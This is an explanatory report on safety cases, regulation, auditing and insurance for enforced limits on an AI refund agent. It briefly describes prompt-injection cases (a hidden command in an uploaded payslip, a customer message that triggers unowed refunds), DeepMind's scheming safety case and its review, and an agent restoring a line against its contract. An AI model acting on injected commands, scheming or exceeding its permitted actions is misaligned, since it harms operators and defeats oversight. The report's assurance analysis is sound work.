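A proof, an attestation report and a payment company's statement each support a different part of the claim that an agent keeps to its limits. A regulator who receives all three still has to judge whether together they support the whole claim. A safety case sets out that reasoning so that someone else can check it. California requires one from driverless-car companies. *Safety cases*, a June 2026 guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that justifies safety at each stage of an installation's life. The term "assurance case" also covers claims about security or reliability.

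Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). In the 1970s, the "structured safety case" added an argument explaining how the design and tests together made the system safe. In the 1990s, engineers began to organise that argument around separate claims supported by evidence, according to *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020).

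A modern safety case starts from a top claim, such as "the agent cannot refund more than £5,000 a day", and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support directly. It includes an argument for why the top claim follows from the smaller ones, along with any assumptions. A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish undercutting defeaters, which leave the evidence too weak, from rebutting defeaters, which contradict the claim. A proof about last month's version of the harness has an undercutting defeater, because it may not hold for the current version. A payment statement showing £5,100 of refunds in one day is a rebutting defeater for the top claim.

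### A case for the refund agent

Suppose the retailer has repaired its harness so that it now blocks any refund that would take the day's total above £5,000. A short safety case for the daily limit needs five claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Strongest defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Every refund the agent requests passes the enforcement point | A proof that the harness has no other path to a payment, and test calls made directly to the refund tool | A newly added tool for goodwill payments contacts the payment program directly |
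| The policy encodes the limit | A solver's comparison of the policy with the stated £5,000 | The policy's definition of "refund" leaves out partial refunds |
| The enforcement code is correct | A machine-checked proof, and tests with simultaneous requests near the limit | The proof assumes one request at a time, but four copies of the harness are running |
| The checked version is running | An attestation report whose hash matches the auditor's | A settings file loads after the measurement and raises the limit |
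| No other program holds a credential that the payment system accepts | The payment company's list of active keys, and a comparison of its statement with the harness's log | A developer has a copy of the approved key, which the list cannot reveal |

The top claim needs all five, so the case fails if any one of them fails. The case for the retailer's original version of the agent fails on the enforcement code.

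The failures differ in how much money they expose. Two copies of the harness that approve refunds at the same instant might exceed the limit by £100. A thief with a copied key could empty the account even if the other four claims remained true, because those claims describe software that the thief never uses. The evidence about credentials is also the weakest in the table, since nobody can prove that a secret has no copies. An auditor with little time should therefore check the credentials first.

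Bloomfield and Rushby want each step of the argument to be deductive, meaning that the smaller claims, if true, guarantee the larger one. The five claims in the table do not quite guarantee the larger claim. If the payment company reads pence as pounds, refunds will be a hundred times too large even though all five claims are true. The case also needs the claim that the payment company pays exactly the amount requested, and only once. Bloomfield and Rushby call this a side claim, and small test payments could support it.

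### How confidence combines

Suppose an auditor is 95% confident in each of the five claims. If the claims are independent, the confidence that all of them are true is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77.

The auditor would need about 99% confidence in each claim to be 95% confident in the whole argument. With every claim at 95%, adding the side claim about the payment company lowers the overall confidence to 74%. The retailer could therefore raise its score by leaving out a condition its argument needs.

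Independence is hard to justify here because one administrator may be able to edit the policy, install a release and copy the payment key. A thief who takes over that person's account could then make three of the claims false at once. Without assuming independence, we can say only that the overall confidence is between 75% and 95%. The lower figure comes from subtracting the five doubts of 5% from 100%, a method that Bloomfield and Rushby consider sound but often highly conservative. The upper figure applies because a case cannot be more certain than its weakest claim. When failures tend to happen together, the true figure is above the 77% that multiplying the five confidence levels gives.

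Multiplying the failure probabilities of two safeguards that protect the same limit is too optimistic if the safeguards can fail together. Suppose the payment company also caps the account's refunds at £5,000 a day, and the auditor is 95% confident in that cap. The limit now fails only if both safeguards fail. If they are independent, the probability of that is about 0.23 × 0.05, or 1%. If the same administrator can raise both limits, it could be as high as 5%.

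Evidence can overlap in the same way. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, compared methods of finding faults in 456 recorded runs of a telephone company's customer-service agent. Two of the methods had 161 flagged runs in common, although independent methods would have shared only about 93. Huang attributes the overlap to labels that the two methods shared, which makes their agreement weaker confirmation than it appears.

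Many practitioners reject such arithmetic. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases. Thirteen viewed numerical methods negatively, and only two had used one on a real system. One objection was that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number", because managers might trust it. Another interviewee imagined telling a regulator that a system was 86% certain not to harm anyone, then having to prove the 86%. The interviewees came from the researchers' own professional networks, so the proportions may not hold for the whole profession. Bloomfield and Rushby also cite an outside review, by Graydon and Holloway, of 12 proposals for calculating confidence, which found that all 12 could give implausible results when their own examples were changed slightly.

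A more useful question is whether a piece of evidence would look different if the claim were false. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a measure of this, where e is the evidence and c the claim:

weight = [P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)].

Suppose the retailer's refunds usually total about £2,000 a day. A month with no day above £5,000 is certain if the software enforces the limit, and perhaps 98% likely if it doesn't, so the month's records have a weight of about 0.01. Now suppose the auditor tries to push a day's total past £5,000 and the system refuses. A refusal is also certain if the limit works, but perhaps only 10% likely if it doesn't, so its weight is about 0.82. These probabilities are guesses, and Bloomfield and Rushby mostly prefer words such as "low" and "high". Even with rough guesses, one afternoon of testing provides much stronger evidence than the month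 of records.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. Its safety case had taken nearly four years and more than £400,000 to produce, according to extracts from the official inquiry in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led that inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reproduces a passage in which he blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. He says writing the safety case became a "tick-box" exercise. A retailer would make the same mistake if it started from 3,000 correct refunds and then looked for documents to support its limit.

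*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) reports that the original manufacturers wrote the Nimrod safety case without involving the crews and engineers at the aircraft's base. The case left 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, open or without proper mitigation. Auditors of military safety cases tended to check the process of writing them rather than whether their arguments were right.

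Haddon-Cave also endorses the safety researcher Tim Kelly's list of traps. One is the "apologetic" case, which admits that something doesn't work as intended and then explains why this is acceptable. A safety case for the retailer's original harness could easily be apologetic, admitting that the harness does not block refunds above £5,000 but arguing that this is acceptable because a manager gets a warning.

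The problem has continued since the Nimrod. Hazards Forum's *Risk regulation and innovation* puts offshore safety cases at 400 to 800 pages, which very few of the workers they protect will ever read. AI could make the problem worse by producing fluent arguments that nobody has thought through, a danger described in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). ONR now expects a nuclear safety case to state where its writers used AI. There is also a more basic doubt, since Sujan et al. (2016) cite studies suggesting a lack of evidence that safety cases are effective for regulatory oversight.

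### Making someone argue the other side

Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases invaluable. The inquiry recommended that the armed forces write shorter cases themselves, with help from the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. It also recommended renaming them "risk cases" so that nobody starts by assuming the aircraft is safe. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence later considered risk cases and rejected them.

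People who write a safety case in-house know the system, but they are likely to believe that it works. Under ONR's guide, the company that runs a plant is therefore responsible for the case, which should be in a form that others can review independently. For the refund agent, the engineers who maintain the harness should write the case, and someone whom the retailer cannot dismiss should try to find flaws in it.

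Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method, makes the search for defeaters part of the case. The writers record each defeater they find, then show that it does not apply or change the system or argument to address it. They must also list any remaining doubts and openly accept them. A separate team may write a countercase, which argues for the opposite of the top claim. For the refund agent, a countercase would argue that someone can get more than £5,000 out of it in a day, and one working method would prove it.

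There is some evidence that looking for defeaters finds real faults. Twelve of the 19 practitioners whom Diemert and colleagues interviewed had used defeaters. One said that the first attempt revealed about 25 problems that earlier safety cases for the same product had missed, around 12 of them hard to fix. The interviewees also complained that they had no rule for when to stop looking. The method also doesn't specify how strong the evidence has to be. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applied it to a case about AI-assisted hacking, found that practitioners have to set their own thresholds.

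Assurance 2.0 cannot make a half-hearted team search harder. But outsiders can easily repeat a permissions case's proof checks, attestation and test refunds, which gives it one advantage over the Nimrod safety case.

### Published safety cases for AI

In 2024 two groups of researchers, led by Clymer and Buhl, proposed safety cases for the most capable AI models, and the UK AI Security Institute made them a research topic. *Safety case template for frontier AI*, by the institute's Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, showed how a developer might argue that a model cannot carry out dangerous cyberattacks. Feakins and colleagues object that such work mostly argues at release that tests have found nothing wrong. In older industries, a safety case also has to explain the design decisions that made the system safe, and it stays in use until the system is retired.

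In a 2025 safety case, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. According to the case, the model would need both exceptional stealth and enough awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and tests showed that it did not have both.

Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months examining this argument with Assurance 2.0. Their report, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), challenges the premise about stealth. Knight Capital's router caused huge losses without stealth, because it had access to the market and the ordinary controls failed. The reviewers also point out that developers are trying to improve some of the abilities that the case relies on the model lacking. And they could not tell whether "the model" included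 its tools and guardrails, because DeepMind had not published a description of the system, which is needed to work out what the software permits.

No developer appears to have published a safety case based on enforced permissions. The DeepMind case and the institute's template are both based on what a model cannot do, so a more capable model can invalidate them. The refund case would still hold if the model changed, but it covers only one limit.

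Barrett and colleagues report that AI developers do not supply safety cases for their models that customers could build into their own safety cases. This matters less for a limit like the retailer's, because the argument for that limit makes no claim about the model. Cases from the companies that supply the harness, the attested machine and the payment service would be more useful. The standards for connecting agents to tools do not fill the gap either, because, as *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) notes, they leave decisions about authority in each application to whoever deploys the agent.

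Some recent academic proposals come closer to a permissions case. In one of Huang's recorded runs, the agent read that a phone line's contract had ended but restored the line anyway, and the benchmark scored the run as a success. An enforcement point that refuses such requests would prevent this, provided that every relevant call passes through it and the records it checks are current. Huang's "assurance ledger" classifies each requirement as established, addressed but not established, or unaddressed. In the refund case, a proof could establish that the code enforces the limit, while the claim that no keys have been copied would be addressed but not established. The ledger seems more informative than a score of 77%, because the regulator can see which claim needs more work.

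Shajari goes further and links the agent's permissions to the current state of the case. The operator declares a maximum, and the agent's actual authority falls below it when a claim loses its support. If the refund agent's attestation report expired overnight, for instance, the enforcement point could cut the daily limit to £500 until a new one arrived. Shajari cautions that writing a requirement into such a system does not guarantee it will be met if nobody can reliably observe or enforce it.

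## What can regulators require and inspect today?

A regulator can require a safety case, a proof or an independent record only if the law allows it to. Its power over an agent depends on whether the operator must state the agent's limits, whether the operator must enforce them, what evidence the operator must keep, and whether the regulator may inspect the system itself. All four vary with the operator's industry and the agent's purpose. The fictional retailer's refund agent falls outside most of the rules below, although it can pay out thousands of pounds a day.

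### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by their use, and the systems it calls "high-risk" carry the heaviest duties. An agent can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that already needs an outside assessment under the product laws in the Act's Annex I. It can also be high-risk if its maker intends it for a use listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants, marking exams or judging whether a person can repay a loan.

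An Annex III system is exempt from the high-risk label if it does only something minor, such as a narrow procedural task, and poses no significant risk, but a system that profiles people is never exempt. A provider, the Act's term for the company that develops a system and puts it on sale or into use, must write down its reasons before relying on this exemption, and national authorities can ask to see them.

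How much an agent is permitted to do hardly affects the classification. An agent that can only rank job applicants is high-risk, but being able to empty a company's bank account does not by itself make an agent high-risk. The refund agent is not on the list. If the retailer also offered loans, an agent that decided who could afford one would be high-risk.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for Annex I products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It attributes the delay to late technical standards and late national arrangements for assessment. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first original deadline.

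When the duties do apply, four of them will matter most to an audit of permissions.

| Duty | What the provider must do | What an auditor could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Describe the system's purpose, design, links to other software and test results, and keep the file for ten years | Some of the stated limits |
| Logging (Article 12) | Build the system to record relevant events automatically, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months | What the agent did, according to its own log |
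| Human oversight (Article 14) | Design the system so that people can monitor, override and stop it | Whether somebody could step in |
| Robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Make the system resist faults and outsiders who try to change its behaviour | Whether some of the limits would survive an attack |

The documentation must state the system's intended purpose, which is vaguer than a capability envelope. A provider might write that its agent "assesses applications for loans of up to €1,000". An inspector could hold the agent to the €1,000 limit, but the file might not list which databases the agent may search or whom it may email.

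No article requires an enforcement point, though Article 15 comes close. Suppose the €1,000 limit exists only in the model's written instructions, and an applicant bypasses it by hiding a command in an uploaded payslip. Article 15 requires measures against outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses in this way, but the measures only have to suit the circumstances and the risks. The provider could therefore argue that a filter for suspicious text is enough.

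Few outsiders will check any of this in advance. Under Article 43, the provider of a loan agent assesses its own system and signs a declaration that it complies. The main exception in Annex III is biometrics, such as face recognition, where a provider needs an outside assessor unless it follows approved standards. Annex I products follow the procedure in their own product law, and the European Union has clarified that adding a high-risk AI system to one does not automatically require an outside assessor. The first outsider to examine a loan agent may therefore be an inspector responding to a complaint.

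#### What an EU inspector may open

National authorities will be able to demand a high-risk system's documentation and the data its developers used. Source code is harder to get. Under *Article 74* of the Act, an authority must make a reasoned request and meet two conditions:

- It needs the code to assess whether the system meets the high-risk requirements.
- It has exhausted tests and checks based on the provider's documents and data, or they have proved insufficient.

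This order makes sense for a simple limit. One direct attempt to approve a €1,001 loan could expose a missing cap without anyone reading the code. If every test passes, the inspector may still need the code to look for faults the tests missed. That seems a good argument that testing has "proved insufficient", but authorities have not yet tried it.

According to the European Commission's official summary, *Article 74*, authorities can use their powers remotely, which suits software. EU product law also lets inspectors obtain a product under a false identity and take it apart. An inspector could presumably apply for a loan as an ordinary customer, in case the operator's software recognises test accounts.

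The 2026 amendments strengthen the powers of the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Office alone now oversees most agents whose maker also made the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. For example, it would normally oversee an agent that Anthropic built on Claude and sold. A national authority would still oversee a loan agent that a retailer built on another company's model, and most systems used in product safety, policing and the courts.

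The Office can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and order a company to keep evidence. It can also order a company to give it access to an AI system and explain how the system works. Among these regimes, this is the clearest power to examine a running agent. A company that refuses an inspection can face a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day it continues to refuse.

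Two other provisions could give a stated limit legal force. The Office can fine a company for giving it incorrect or misleading information, even when the company was free not to answer. Giving the Office a false list of an agent's permissions would therefore be an offence in itself. A company under investigation may also offer commitments that the Office can make binding. A commitment that the agent will email only the applicant would then be enforceable, although the Office would still have to find out whether the software complied with it.

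### The United Kingdom

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), does not plan extra regulations for AI and relies on existing rules for financial firms. The Consumer Duty requires a firm to avoid causing foreseeable harm to its customers. Another set of rules makes named senior managers answerable for what the firm does.

In October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice drawn from its supervision and from programmes in which firms test AI with its help. The examples concern consumer protection, governance and operational resilience, according to an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). They are meant to help firms apply the existing rules and do not add to them. Latham & Watkins expects closer scrutiny, so it advises firms to compare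 their own uses of AI with the examples and to have evidence ready. The FCA also says that agents need clear limits to protect consumers, as O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*.

A second page, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), followed on 24 November and addresses technology companies and social media platforms as well as financial firms. According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), a firm has to show that it understands how much autonomy its system has, what risks this creates, and which controls can manage those risks in real time and under stress. The firm stays responsible even if another company built the system.

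A manager can understand a control without knowing whether it works. The retailer's staff might explain their daily refund limit perfectly and never have noticed that the harness pays refunds above it. To satisfy a sceptical supervisor, a firm would do well to explain the control and also report what happened when someone tried a request it should block.

The FCA also wants firms to prepare for customers who use their own agents. A bank should work out how it can tell that it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do, even though it neither runs the agent nor can examine it. It should also consider whether to accept payments on an agent's instructions at all.

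Companies outside finance can fall under these rules because of what their agents do. The FCA warned that a company needs its authorisation if the company's agent gives financial advice or provides payment services, even if the company calls itself a technology provider. The warning came on the day Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in Britain. Seers (2026), in *UK Financial Watchdog Delivers AI Warning as Meta Launches Adapted Muse*, reports that the British version can renew car insurance and chase refunds but, unlike the American one, cannot access a user's bank balance. Meta said it would connect Muse to banks only after speaking to regulators and getting any licences it needed. So the law has probably already narrowed one agent's permissions, although the public has only Meta's description of the new limits.

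#### Permissions in other British proposals

An FCA review of AI and cyber resilience mentions guardrails that include limits on a model's permissions, human approval for riskier actions and controls on access to sensitive systems (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). The review introduces no new rules or expectations, so a firm would not be in breach solely for running an agent without these guardrails.

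The FCA's board also commissioned a longer study from Sheldon Mills, then one of the FCA's senior officials. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) describes five roles for a person working with AI, from an operator who uses it as a tool to an observer who watches it act continuously "within agreed limits". The limits matter much more when the person is an observer, because nobody looks at each action before it happens.

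The law firm Addleshaw Goddard highlights the review's call for consumers to be able to give agents authority that is bounded, revocable and verifiable. A customer might, for example, give an agent such authority to move her savings to better accounts.

- *Bounded* authority might let it move up to £500 a month between accounts in her own name.
- *Revocable* authority would end when she cancelled it, and her bank would then refuse the agent's requests.
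- *Verifiable* authority would let the bank confirm these terms without taking the agent's word for them.

The bank would also have to know which agent is asking and for whom. Britain does not yet define an agent's identity, and the review warns that companies may develop incompatible standards. The review's recommendations are not binding until the FCA acts on them. A paper from the DRCF, a forum of four British regulators that includes the FCA, is likewise meant to inform debate. Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026) nevertheless treats the review as part of a body of work that shows where regulators' expectations are heading.

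Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has said that current frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that human approval of every action is unlikely to be realistic, according to Pinsent Masons. If she is right, software will have to block the actions that nobody has time to review, and regulators will need a way to check that it does.

#### How many firms this affects

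A survey by the Bank of England and the FCA suggests that the need to check agents' permissions is already common in finance. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports answers from the 105 firms that completed the questions on agents. Eighty per cent had deployed agents, 46% had agents that carry out actions within predefined rules, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to within the next year, for sensitive work such as starting payments or executing trades.

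The survey asked firms what they do and did not test their software, so the 46% reflects only stated rules. Some of those rules may exist only in a prompt. Firms also may not always check that their rules are followed, since 94% had a company-wide AI policy or set of principles, but only about half reported continuous monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems.

#### What the FCA can inspect

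The FCA can demand documents and information from any firm it regulates. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, it can also require a report from a "skilled person", an outside expert it appoints or approves. This power isn't specific to AI, but the FCA could use it to have an expert call a bank's payment tool directly and try to exceed the tool's limit.

It could not ordinarily do this to the retailer, which sells kettles and is not a financial firm. The retailer has no duty to publish its refund limits, but British consumer law forbids it to mislead customers, for example by advertising that a person reviews every refused refund when nobody does. A retailer that makes no statement about its agent faces much less risk under that law than one that makes a detailed but inaccurate statement.

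### The United States

Most American federal work on agents is voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes guidance and helps develop standards but does not regulate businesses. Its AI Agent Standards Initiative, which began in early 2026, encourages industry to agree on standards for secure agents that can work together. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues belongs to a related project, also voluntary, on how agents prove their identity and receive authority.

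A NIST draft on documentation, AI 300-1, leaves the documentation of whole systems to future work, although a permissions audit needs that part most. A description of the refund agent's model would not cover the payment key, the settings file or the harness, which together determine how much money can leave the account.

FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers, warns in its 2026 oversight report that an AI agent may act beyond the scope its user intended and that its many steps can be hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider how to track an agent's actions and restrict what it can do. The report creates no new obligations, but FINRA's existing rules on supervision and record-keeping still bind brokers when they give work to an agent.

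The strictest American rule on enforced limits is the market access rule, which Knight Capital broke in 2012. It is the only regime discussed here that plainly requires an operator both to set numerical limits and to refuse actions beyond them. The rule makes no exception for orders chosen by a language model, so it covers a broker whose agent trades on an exchange. Government and FINRA examiners can inspect the broker's records.

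Outside such industries, the main federal protection is the ban on deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission could investigate a retailer that falsely told customers its agent never shares their data. As in Britain, the violation would be the false statement, so the business could avoid that risk by promising less.

### Who would do the checking?

Legal powers are of little use to an authority without both the right access and staff who know how to use it. Stephen Casper and colleagues' 2024 paper *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* distinguishes three kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a system and read its outputs. White-box access lets the auditor examine the model's internal workings, including its parameters. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built and tested the system, such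 as its code, documentation and internal results. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests alone miss too much and can mislead an auditor about how a system will behave in other settings.

An auditor checking an agent's permissions needs access to more than the chat window, but does not need the model's parameters, because the enforced limits do not depend on them. This removes one of the main objections to audits, since parameters are an AI company's most valuable secret and many operators only rent their models. The law is uneven in how much it helps auditors get access beyond the chat window.

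| Access | What it can show about a limit | Who can demand it |
|---|---|---|
| The chat window | How the model responds to a forbidden request | Nobody needs to, because anyone can pose as a customer |
| Documents, settings and logs | Limits missing on paper, and recorded breaches | EU authorities for high-risk systems, the FCA for its firms, and examiners for US brokers |
| Direct calls to the tools | That the software lets a forbidden action through | The EU's AI Office through an order for access, and probably the FCA through a skilled person |
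| The harness's source code | Whether a proof covers every route to a payment | EU authorities once both conditions are met, and elsewhere perhaps through general powers |

An operator may fear that a leaked copy of its code would help thieves. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or through a secure remote connection, under legal duties like those that bind financial auditors. The AI Act also requires authorities that receive source code to keep it confidential.

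Voluntary access can produce useful results. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents after the company gave METR's testers deep access. But operators that volunteer can choose the auditor, the dates and the systems to be inspected, and those with the most to hide can decline.

#### Skills and accreditation

Checking one agent takes several kinds of expertise. Reviewers must be able to read the harness's code and find every route to a payment, judge whether a formal statement means the same as the promise in ordinary English, and understand payment systems well enough to ask about spare keys. A supervisor trained in finance or product safety will rarely have all of these skills.

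Authorities are trying to fill the gap in different ways. The European Union instructs the Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent staff with "in-depth competences", and the Office may hire independent experts and auditors. Under the agentic supervisory model that Mills proposes, the FCA would build AI tools that look for patterns of harm across many firms. These tools might detect that several banks' agents had started to move money in the same way. But because they would monitor what agents did, they could not detect that a limit was missing if no agent had yet exceeded it.

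There seems to be no established accreditation for people who audit agents' permissions. The nearest is for auditors who certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The standard covers whether a company has suitable policies and processes, so a company could be certified even if its refund tool can pay any amount. In the EU, governments designate the outside assessors, known as notified bodies. Those already approved under certain product laws may, under some conditions, assess high-risk AI from July 2026 to January 2028. The duties for those products begin about six months later, so many of these bodies will need a further designation.

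A regulator could start accrediting auditors with a practical exam. Candidates might receive a copy of a harness with ten planted faults, such as a spending limit that doesn't apply to yen or a second payment key, and those who found most of them would be licensed. The exam would measure competence better than a certificate of attendance does, but the regulator would have to keep inventing new faults because candidates would soon learn the usual ones.

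#### Who pays

An auditor who depends on an operator for next year's fee has a reason to inspect less thoroughly. Common Criteria laboratories have this problem because the vendor chooses and pays them. Paying for every inspection with public money would avoid it, but an authority might then be able to afford very few.

Under some regimes, the regulator chooses the auditor and the audited company pays. The FCA can appoint a skilled person and make the firm pay. For agents under the AI Office that need an outside assessment, the Commission will entrust the work to a notified body acting on its behalf, and the provider will pay that body directly. The Commission can withdraw the work if the body does it badly. The Office can reclaim the full cost of its supervision from a company if it finds a breach, so the public pays for inspections that find none.

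Auditing the refund agent could be fairly inexpensive. An auditor might need an afternoon to send forbidden requests and several days to read the harness. Later checks should cost less if a computer can rerun the proof. The retailer still has no legal reason to pay for even the afternoon of testing unless a customer or an insurer demands it.

### The four questions by regime

| Regime | Must it state limits? | Must it enforce them? | What evidence must it keep? | May the authority inspect the system? |
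|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk agents (binding from December 2027 or August 2028) | Partly, as an intended purpose and known limitations | Indirectly, through robustness and cybersecurity | A technical file for ten years and logs for at least six months | Yes, with two conditions for source code |
| UK financial firms (existing rules binding, AI examples for guidance) | No full list, but the FCA expects clear limits | Indirectly, through duties such as preventing foreseeable harm | Enough to show that it understands and controls the agent | Yes, if necessary through a skilled person |
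| US brokers with market access (binding) | Yes, for financial exposure | Yes, before each order reaches the market | A written description of controls, annual reviews and certificates | Yes, through government and FINRA examiners |
| NIST's work on agents (voluntary) | No | No | None | No |
| The British retailer's refund agent (general consumer law) | No, but its statements must not mislead | No | Nothing specific to agents | Only in an investigation under general law |

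## What would an insurer need to know?

An insurer can give the retailer a reason to test its refund agent where the law gives none. A regulator wants to know whether the agent keeps to its stated limits, so a £101 refund is a breach if the limit is £100. The extra £1 would matter little to an insurer, which needs to estimate how often the agent will lose money and how much it could lose each time. If the insurer is unsure of either, it can charge more.

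### Pricing the refund agent

Suppose a dishonest customer finds a message that makes the agent pay refunds nobody is owed, and uses it until somebody notices. If the harness enforces the £5,000 daily limit and the retailer stops the misuse within three days, the loss is at most

3 × £5,000 = £15,000.

If the limit is only stated, the loss could be whatever the payment account holds, say £400,000. The £15,000 figure rests on four assumptions:

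- The limit covers every copy of the harness and every credential for the account.
- The misuse falls within three calendar days. If it starts at 11 pm and lasts 72 hours, it uses four days' allowances and can cost £20,000.
- Somebody really does notice in time. A proof about the harness can't establish this, because it depends on who checks the payment records and how often.
- The only loss is the refunded money, with no legal costs or leaked data.

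The £400,000 figure also assumes that the account cannot be overdrawn and that no new sales refill it while the misuse continues.

An insurer prices a policy by multiplying the size of a loss by its frequency. Suppose it expects one such incident every five years and assumes a loss of £15,000 whenever the limit works.

| Insurer's confidence that the software enforces the limit | Average loss per incident | Expected loss per year |
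|---|---|---|
| 100% | £15,000 | £3,000 |
| 99% | £18,850 | £3,770 |
| 90% | £53,500 | £10,700 |
| 0% | £400,000 | £80,000 |

A regulator who is 90% confident still has to decide whether the agent passes, while an insurer can price the policy to reflect the remaining doubt. Better evidence is therefore worth money, because raising the insurer's confidence from 90% to 99% cuts the expected loss by £6,930 a year.

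A proof can't establish the "one incident every five years" figure, which depends on how many people try to cheat the agent and how well the model resists them. Past losses may be a poor guide to either. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues point out in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) that the length of tasks agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, so statistics on past losses will lag behind the agents in use. An enforced limit helps the insurer because it caps the loss whichever model the retailer uses.

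### Relying on the applicant's word

Insurers that cover hacking losses have often relied on what applicants say about their security. They commonly ask whether a company uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone.

In April 2022 the American insurer Travelers issued a cyber policy to International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois. According to JD Supra's summary of Travelers' complaint, the application required ICS's chief executive to sign a form about the company's use of multi-factor authentication. Criminals attacked ICS with ransomware in May. Browne Jacobson, a law firm, says Travelers then found that ICS had used multi-factor authentication to protect only its firewall, not its server or other systems.

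On 6 July Travelers asked a federal court to cancel the policy, arguing that it would not have issued it had it known the truth (Insurance Journal, *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use*, 2022). ICS agreed to the cancellation, so the court never had to decide whether the allegations were true. The agreement of 26 August made the policy "null and void, from its inception", with no cover for past, present or future claims (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2022).

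If the allegations were right, ICS had a control in one place but had told its insurer, Travelers, that the control applied much more widely. Travelers found out only after the attack. Forrester's *Who's Responsible For Cyber Insurance Policy Misrepresentations?* concludes from the case that failing to validate such statements is costly for both parties.

The retailer could easily make the same mistake in good faith. Suppose the insurer asks on its application form whether software limits the agent's daily payments. A manager opens the settings file, sees £5,000 and ticks "yes", without knowing that the harness only sends a warning and then pays. The insurer charges a premium suited to a £15,000 loss. After a £400,000 theft, the insurer's investigators read the harness code for the first time, and the retailer may have no cover. Whether an honest error has this result depends on the policy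 and its governing law.

### What insurers offered in late 2026

For years most business policies did not mention AI, and so covered many of the losses it caused. Lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). In January 2026 Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies. One of them, CG4047, removes cover for injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI. The form's definition of generative AI includes any system that is trained on data and can create text, so the exclusion would apply to the refund agent.

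In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally, whose company sells insurers evidence for pricing AI risks, says most companies have not bought AI-specific policies. Hinton adds that many have lost their AI cover anyway. John Doyle, the chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

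Cyber insurers have mostly clarified their wording instead of excluding AI, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). QBE, for example, still covers a conventional cyber incident if AI leads to it. But most cyber policies are written for security events such as unauthorised access, and an agent can lose money using access that its operator deliberately gave it. The refund agent does this when it pays £900 with the retailer's own credential. Some insurers may decide that cyber cover excludes a costly decision by an agent that is working as designed. A general liability policy would not help either, since it covers harm to other people and the missing money is the retailer's own.

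Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL sell insurance specifically for AI, covering such risks as a model performing worse than expected or producing false information. Newer firms include Testudo, a startup backed by Lloyd's of London (Ross, 2026), and Klaimee, which evaluates and scores agents before insuring them (Coverager, *Klaimee raises $5.5 million*). A third startup, Harbor, wants to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad calls and insure the remaining risk (Insurance Business, *AI exclusions are spreading*, 2026). An insurer that ran the enforcement point would know much more about the enforced permissions than it could learn from a form, provided that the agent had no other way to make a payment.

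#### AIUC-1

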